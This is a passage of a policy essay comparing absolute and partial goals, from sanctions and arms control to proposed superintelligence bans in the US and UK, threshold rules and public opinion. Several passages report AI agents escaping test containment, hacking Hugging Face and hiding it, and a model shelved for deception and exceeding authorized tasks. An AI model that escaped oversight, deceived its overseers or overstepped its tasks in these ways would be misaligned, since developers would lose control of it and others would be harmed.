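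The scoring is also debatable. Hufbauer and colleagues rated each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sender achieved its goal and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two. They counted 9 or more as a success, so a case could qualify if the sender partly achieved its goal and sanctions contributed modestly. But some of the failures were sanctions that nobody expected to work. President George H. W. Bush, for example, imposed sanctions on China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre mainly to express disapproval.

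An earlier edition reported 40 successes in 115 cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. In a more damaging criticism, the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 and argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. If he is right, there are too few successes to compare different kinds of goal.

The advantage of modest goals may also have shrunk. Updated figures in Cato Unbound show 7 successes in 11 attempts up to 1969 and 16 in 35 from 1970 to 2014, but with so few early cases, the drop could easily be chance.

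### What terrorist groups win

Abrahms (2006) studied 28 terrorist groups on the US State Department's list and judged that they had achieved only 3 of their 42 aims. Abrahms classed aims over territory, such as expelling a foreign army, as limited, and aims to destroy a country or transform its political system as maximalist. The groups achieved 3 of their 8 limited aims and none of their maximalist ones.

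Abrahms thinks the choice of victims explains more than the choice of aims, because groups that mainly attacked civilians never won. Sorting the aims both ways suggests that the two may both matter:

| Main targets | Limited aims achieved | Maximalist aims achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Military or diplomatic | 3 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Civilian | 0 of 3 | 0 of 18 |

(Abrahms gives 22 maximalist aims instead of 25, leaving out three on which groups had "limited success".)

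The numbers are very small, and two of the three successes were Hezbollah's, which drove foreign peacekeepers and then Israeli forces out of southern Lebanon. Hezbollah also wanted to destroy Israel and made no progress toward that goal. The third success was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which they lost when the army destroyed them in 2009.

The coding has other weaknesses. Nine of the 42 aims, such as breaking up an alliance, fit neither category. The list includes only groups that were still active in 2001, so it omits any that had won and disbanded. *The effectiveness of terrorism* points out that terrorism may often succeed as a way of communicating, which a count of policy changes does not measure. Aims and targets also may not be separate causes. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, propose that the scope of a group's aims influences whom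 it attacks. If so, a maximalist aim could do some of its damage by leading a group to attack civilians.

### Zero enrichment in Iran

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Because the same centrifuges can produce both, the United States has often demanded that Iran do no enrichment at all. A complete ban is easier for inspectors to check, since any working centrifuge would be a violation. Iran also hid its enrichment plant at Natanz until 2002, which gave other governments good reason to distrust a limited deal.

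Most of the figures below come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites:

| Date | Centrifuges | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2003, talks with Europe | 164 in a test cascade | Almost none |
| November 2013, interim deal | About 19,000 installed | About 7,150 kg at up to 5%, and 196 kg at up to 20% |
| Limits in the 2015 deal | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich | 300 kg at up to 3.67% |
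| May 2018, American withdrawal | 5,060 enriching | 124 kg |
| June 2025, before the strikes | Roughly 20,000, many of them much faster models | About 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at up to 60% |
| February 2026, start of the war | No reliable count | No verified figure |

(The 2013 figures and the 300 kg limit are weights of uranium gas, about two-thirds of which is uranium. The later figures are for uranium alone.)

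In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment, apparently because it feared an American invasion. President George W. Bush stayed out of the talks and insisted that Iran give up enrichment entirely. In March 2005 Iran offered to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but the Europeans also wanted a complete end to enrichment. The talks failed, and Iran resumed enriching in early 2006.

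In Pauly's account, the demand for zero enrichment and the later decision to drop it only partly explain why the talks failed and a deal was reached in 2015. By June 2006 the United States and other powers were offering Iran the prospect of eventually enriching on its own territory, and Iran still refused. American officials still demanded that Iran suspend enrichment first, and would not discuss a promise not to attack. Richard Nephew, an American sanctions official, later said that President Obama's 2013 offer to allow enrichment was "not as big a deal" as people think.

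Sanctions had also become far more painful. Iran's crude oil exports halved between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 percent from 2012 to 2014. Negotiators then separated the nuclear dispute from those over missiles and terrorism, so Iran could get relief by settling the nuclear dispute alone. Accepting some Iranian enrichment was probably necessary for a deal, but it wasn't enough on its own.

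The 2015 deal removed two-thirds of Iran's centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, and it imposed intrusive inspections. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 or 15 years. This is a version of Reiter's worry, because Iran could comply until the limits expired and then expand its nuclear program.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018, while Iran was still keeping within its limits, and his administration presented twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment. Iran's oil exports soon fell to just over a million barrels a day, the level that had led it to negotiate in 2013, and by 2020 they were below half a million. This time Iran expanded its nuclear programme and eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent. Iran conceded less under greater economic pressure, but both the size of the demand and Iran's trust in American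 promises had changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Manara Magazine (2026) argues that the withdrawal destroyed the value of any later American assurance. That is probably too strong, since Iran kept negotiating, but the problem was serious. In 2021 Iranian negotiators asked President Biden's team to guarantee that no future president would leave a revived deal. One American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." Survey experiments by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, who set out the theory in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, also suggest that a reputation for breaking past bargains makes later assurances less believable.

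American demands shifted again in 2025. In April the envoy Steve Witkoff suggested Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent, and a day later said it had to stop enriching completely. A proposal at the end of May reportedly allowed some enrichment for a time, but Trump then said publicly there would be none. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, after five rounds of US-Iran talks and two days before the sixth. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. Inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium, which had included enough enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

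The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that lasted until a ceasefire in April. The governments were also in conflict over Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and Israel made its own decisions about when to strike, so it would be an overstatement to say that the demand for zero enrichment caused the war. But more than two decades of American pressure had not permanently ended enrichment, and Iran had far more enriched uranium in 2025 than when the demand began.

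Even the war did not end the dispute over Iran's uranium. In early June, Washington insisted that Iran hand over its near-weapons-grade uranium, according to Naharnet's *Rubio says enriched uranium key issue in Iran talks, no deal yet* (2026). Days later, Iran said any deal had to recognize its right to enrich uranium and to keep the material (AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*). The interim memorandum that followed required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute the uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Dilution reduces the danger but does not eliminate it. In November, Iran again refused to send its uranium abroad, and talks were continuing, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026).

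### North Korea and Libya

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the deal collapsed. This episode is good evidence for Reiter's warning about limited deals.

The freeze, though flawed, seems to have restrained North Korea's nuclear programme more than the demand for "complete" disarmament that followed. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. In 2018 its leader, Kim Jong Un, promised Trump to work towards "complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula, but the two governments never agreed on what that meant. When they met again in Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to close the main nuclear complex in return for relief from the most important sanctions. Trump wanted more, and they left without a deal.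 North Korea had enough plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs in 1994, and by 2025 it had about 50 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

Libya is a better example for supporters of total demands. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes completely. Pauly credits the invasion of Iraq with making the threat credible, and months of secret diplomacy with persuading Qaddafi that disarming would not simply make an attack easier. The demand was total for weapons but left him in power. Eight years later, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow and kill him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

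### Total and partial arms agreements

The most ambitious arms control proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, came when only the United States had nuclear weapons. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Security Council's permanent members could not have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Each side's proposal required the other to take the greater risk at the start, and neither government would do so. A more modest plan might have failed too, because Stalin was determined to get a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.

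The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 succeeded by leaving out underground tests. Negotiations on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow to check suspected underground tests. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered two or three. The treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance.

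The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again, and radioactive fallout declined. But the arms race continued with underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The best argument against partial agreements is that they can remove the most visible harm, and with it much of the pressure to deal with the rest. A complete test ban followed in 1996 but has never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused. Any one of them can block it, which is the same weakest-link problem that eradication faces.

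The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is a total ban with no inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it while building a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

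The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is also a total ban, but its members have to declare their stocks and let inspectors watch them destroy those stocks. By July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, they had destroyed all the declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Some members cheated despite the inspections. Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and used sarin again in 2017. Russian agents used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in England in 2018.

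### What made total bans hold

Inspection clearly helped with chemical weapons, but it can't be the whole explanation. Total bans seem to hold best when powerful governments don't much want the weapon. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty, partly because its military saw little use for them. Congress also ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, before the treaty that banned them. By contrast, no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them.

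Arms control also depends on inspectors being able to find what is banned. Chemical stockpiles are bulky and take years to destroy, whereas a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or grow anthrax. Proposed AI treaties would face a similar difficulty if they had to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same chips. Gradual destruction helps build trust because each side can watch the other disarm before it finishes disarming itself. The Baruch Plan also had stages, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should go first.

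The chemical weapons ban is also less rigid in practice than it sounds. A country may keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection, and factories have to declare many other chemicals only above set quantities. These thresholds let inspectors concentrate on amounts that could matter in a war. When Syria cheated, the other members investigated and suspended some of Syria's rights instead of treating the whole ban as a failure.

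## The AI goals now put to lawmakers

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans substances that chemists can name and weigh, a law against superintelligence has to describe a system that may not exist yet, clearly enough that a developer knows when to stop. Legislators in Washington and London both attempted this in September 2026, and their descriptions were very different.

### The American bill

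Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the act would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It would also ban any system that could work out how to wipe out or disempower humanity and then do it.

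The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, a rough measure of a model's scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

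The ban succeeds only if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and it has no end date. The pause ends once the department has hired its staff and issued its rules, even if nobody has learned to control these systems. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, while a president who disliked it could end it quickly by filling the posts and issuing lenient rules.

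*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, says the department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This assumes that inspectors would find the system while people could still destroy it. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

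The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Around the start of December, Sanders was still urging senators to act, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, and no hearing or vote had been reported. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

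The same deadline applies to two related bills. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which went to committee in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Republican senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the government test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has been in committee since September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no floor debate on it.

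### Could the ban reach existing models?

The summary of 3 September defined superintelligence more broadly than the bill introduced 20 days later. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models arguably met that definition already. The bill, as Stan describes it, requires a system to outperform humans in most domains or tasks.

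The new wording still does not specify which humans the system has to beat. Suppose the department lists 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 80 of them, the average professional at 45 and the best human at 15. The model is an illegal superintelligence if "human" means the average adult, but legal under the other two readings. The result also depends on which tasks are listed, since the same model would score higher on a list with more programming tasks and fewer plumbing tasks.

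This problem already arises in practice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional did. The model falls short of the professionals on most projects, but most adults couldn't complete a freelance architecture or animation project at all, so the same result could put it ahead of them.

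The part of the bill on warning signs may matter more. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these only as a sign to watch for. If the precursors are grounds for a ban, the bill clearly reaches existing models, since a model that can write a convincing con artist in a novel has the capacity to deceive. In a real incident over the summer, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

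A department could fix much of this by publishing its tests and naming the human comparison group. Until then, developers would have to guess at both and would risk a 20-year sentence if they were wrong.

### The British bill

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It doesn't compare machines with human intelligence.

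This definition is closer to what people fear. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to the state, while a much narrower system that could disable the police's computers might be illegal. Nobody can safely and fully test whether a system could defeat the army, so the draft relies on precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and research goals.

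Computing power is the main resource. Large providers would have to keep a register of their customers and how much computing power each gets. The skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and designing weapons or other dangerous technology, and they count only if the system can use them without meaningful human direction. Anyone who deliberately made a material improvement in one of these skills would be treated as helping to develop superintelligence and could be sentenced to up to life in prison. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would order the destruction of the models involved.

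The prohibited research goal is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI without a person approving their aims and methods at each important stage. This part of the bill would affect current practice. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, though under human supervision. A laboratory in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London, could continue such work only if its staff approved each important stage in advance.

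The skills provisions could be just as restrictive, because a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at hacking. The draft requires ministers to write rules for such side effects, and it presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever a precursor skill materially improves. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. Even so, many companies would probably stop improving general-purpose models in Britain, so the ban on superintelligence would come close to freezing the development of current AI there.

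ControlAI's plan for checking compliance is much more developed than the American one. Inspectors could enter premises and test a system without letting the company watch, so the company couldn't train its next model to pass. Ministers would also have to set up a scheme for people to report accidental results without fear of prosecution if they had taken the required precautions. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA under a similar scheme.

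The draft contains no provision for lifting the British ban, so only Parliament could end it, by repealing the act. Ministers would have to review the required precautions every six months and seek a worldwide prohibition.

The bill is unlikely to pass. Private members' bills very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and this one lacks government support, although more than 70 MPs and peers have asked for it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said a ban wasn't the right approach but that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

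In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister answered that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". That makes sense for a medical chatbot or a hiring tool, but it does little about agents that escape during a company's testing, before there are any users. The government knows about such cases, because Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, listed incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute.

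### A statement and a treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No current model does this. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

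The statement is not binding and has no enforcement plan, but unlike either bill it gives conditions for lifting the ban. These are broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The conditions concern the right things, but they are vague, because nobody has said what share of AI researchers or voters would be enough. Climate scientists also had a broad consensus for decades before many politicians accepted it.

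The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has argued for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, has the most detailed plan for a worldwide ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of all but small clusters of AI chips would have to register the clusters and let inspectors check how they are used. People could keep using existing AI applications. The agreement would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk, which might take decades.

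MIRI's limit is about a twentieth of the computing that went into GPT-4, but developers keep getting more out of the same computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would achieve as much as one of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations today, which is more than GPT-4 needed. A fixed limit on computing therefore gets looser every year unless efficiency research slows down, so MIRI would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. That ban would be much harder to check, because research ideas can't be detected through electricity use as data centres can. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

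### Human control without a ban

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This goal is absolute, because a single loss of control would violate it, but it doesn't forbid any technology. It would allow a superintelligence that people could reliably correct and shut down.

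Burnham wants countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has suggested that a British AI law should wait until countries have agreed on principles.

The goal is simple to state, but someone will have to define losing control. The OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the company took nearly two weeks to notice. OpenAI could presumably still shut them down once it did. Companies kept to the principle through the summer if control means being able to stop a system eventually, but they have already broken it several times if control means that systems stay within their instructions.

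Agreement may also be hard to get in the G20. According to Forkast, all its members endorsed the American-sponsored Carolina Principles in early September 2026, which advise against creating new regulators for AI.

### Thresholds without numbers

Most of the rules that already apply to advanced AI are closer to threshold goals. They let companies build more powerful models as long as they manage the risk. The main ones are:

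| Measure | Who must comply | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Add safeguards, or stop, when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability | Mostly the company |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Companies that signed it; the safety chapter covers models presumed to pose systemic risk, usually those above 10²⁵ operations | Set criteria for acceptable risk, test models against them and report serious incidents | The European Commission |
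| SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Report critical safety incidents; the larger ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it | State officials, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies that signed it | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | Nobody with power to enforce it |

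None of these measures sets an acceptable level of risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. The EU code requires each company to write its own criteria. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the Paris Call has no common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed it. By contrast, health officials knew in advance that they would meet the leprosy target at one case per 10,000 people.

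A draft American bill, which has no legal force, comes a little closer. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and provides for independent organizations to verify what companies do.

Most of the thresholds in these measures are based on the amount of computing used to train a model, and they become outdated quickly. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models would fall below the cutoffs in SB 53 and Hawley's bill, although they are far more capable than any model available when legislators chose that number. California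 does require officials to recommend updates to its definitions each year, starting in 2027.

EU enforcement is the strictest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such tests.

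### Two companies that held back

When Senator Sanders announced the bill, his office quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and said none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their words. That criticism is weaker now but still has some force.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Here a threshold goal worked as intended and stopped a product launch. But OpenAI had set the standard and judged the result itself, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about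 seven weeks later. Delaying a release also does not reduce the danger from a model the company keeps using internally.

Anthropic went further and delayed training. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training run for its next model. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

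The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, made a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's researchers can use the time to prepare a better training run and its competitors aren't waiting. But the model relies on many uncertain assumptions, and it doesn't measure the benefit of the security work that Anthropic says the delay is for, which could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day.

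The forecast does suggest that a company can't give the world much more time by pausing alone, so supporters of a compulsory pause for everyone could reasonably cite it.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the choice between banning superintelligence and racing to build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. New capabilities may arrive quickly, but businesses, hospitals and governments take decades to reorganize around them, which leaves time to correct mistakes. They also think people can use familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, and limits on what a system can access, to control advanced AI without solving alignment first.

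Their main policy goal is resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm when it occurs. This includes better cyber defences, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and support for a free press. Everyone who uses AI has some part in this work, and officials can judge progress by how quickly institutions detect and recover from harm. Like disease control, the work never ends, but it doesn't have even a "locally acceptable level" to aim for.

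Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because such policies need intrusive enforcement and create single points of failure. If a country relies on nobody else having a dangerous model, one leak can leave it with no defence. This is a good objection to a ban that replaces other precautions. It is weaker against a ban that adds to them, such as ControlAI's draft, which would also require the government to prepare plans for a superintelligence and rehearse them every six months.

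Their later statements narrow the dispute. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, they and several contributors to *AI 2027*, a much more alarming forecast, agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Both groups said that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for AI rapidly improving itself in secret.

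So resilience is a policy for people who think superintelligence is far off, or that its effects would spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer it as a sufficient answer if strong AI arrives within a few years. A government that adopts their approach still has to estimate how likely that is.

### Winning the race

President Trump's goal is also absolute, but he wants the United States to be first to reach the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban. His administration's main AI policy document, from July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September 2026, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

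It is unclear what would count as winning. If it means building superintelligence first, success depends on controlling it, and Sobel told Parliament that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". If it means staying ahead of China, the race can never end, because the lead has to be maintained every year, just as a country that has eliminated measles has to keep vaccinating. Nobody has to comply with the goal or check it, and the administration hasn't said how large a lead it would need before slowing down.

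People can take the risks seriously and still favor racing. If China would build superintelligence anyway, an American ban might only mean that a rival government controlled it, or failed to control it. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct American diplomats to seek such an agreement, but the pause would start immediately, without waiting for China.

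The administration has not treated every rule as a threat to its lead. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These remarks are consistent with some safety rules that slow development only slightly. Such rules could probably include tests and incident reports, but not a pause of unknown length.

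## How the public and lawmakers respond to absolute AI goals

Supporters of the American and British bills hope that public alarm about superintelligence will eventually get the bills passed. But talk of human extinction may not persuade people, or it may convince them that AI is dangerous without making them want a ban. Much of the research on this comes from groups that campaign on AI, so it matters who ran each study.

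### Talk of extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk, the theme that covers extinction, came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

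This method only ranks messages against each other, so a theme could come last and still persuade many people. For example, extinction could rank last even if a message about it got 25 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about jobs got 30. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the score for mental health. Jobs was the winning theme, and people in focus groups cared a lot about it, but they rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political matter and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

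Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and other organizations, wrote the paper to help campaigners win public support for AI regulation. But they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to lose.

They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. They also discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They think this was because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, extinction messages should work better once AI has done something frightening.

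That may have happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which liberals and conservatives used dials to react to scripts as they heard them. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described the Hugging Face incident, and participants stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

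Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. The second script also differed in other ways, such as its admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Most participants had not heard of the incident before the session, and it can't change many minds if few people know about it.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included an emergency off switch and mandatory incident reports, but not a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners may therefore need to talk about extinction only if they want something stronger than safeguards.

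National polls also suggest, though less clearly, that the 2025 ranking is out of date. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). But the same poll found growing fears about jobs and education, which are close to the themes that were already winning. In September, 63 percent feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In earlier polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60 percent already worried about losing control of AI, though the questions differ, so the comparison is loose. Most people were probably worried before 2026 but ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A real incident may do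 more to change that ranking than to make more people worried.

A longer argument may also work better than a one-line message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. Eighty-nine people completed the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and their median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent.

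The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The 15 people who had read only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

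These people had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the study. They may also have felt some pressure to agree, and the study did not check whether their new opinions lasted. For comparison, the median AI researcher put the chance at 5 percent in a 2023 survey. But if talk of extinction made people shut out the subject, as the theory about avoiding thoughts of death predicts, the newcomers should have been the hardest to persuade.

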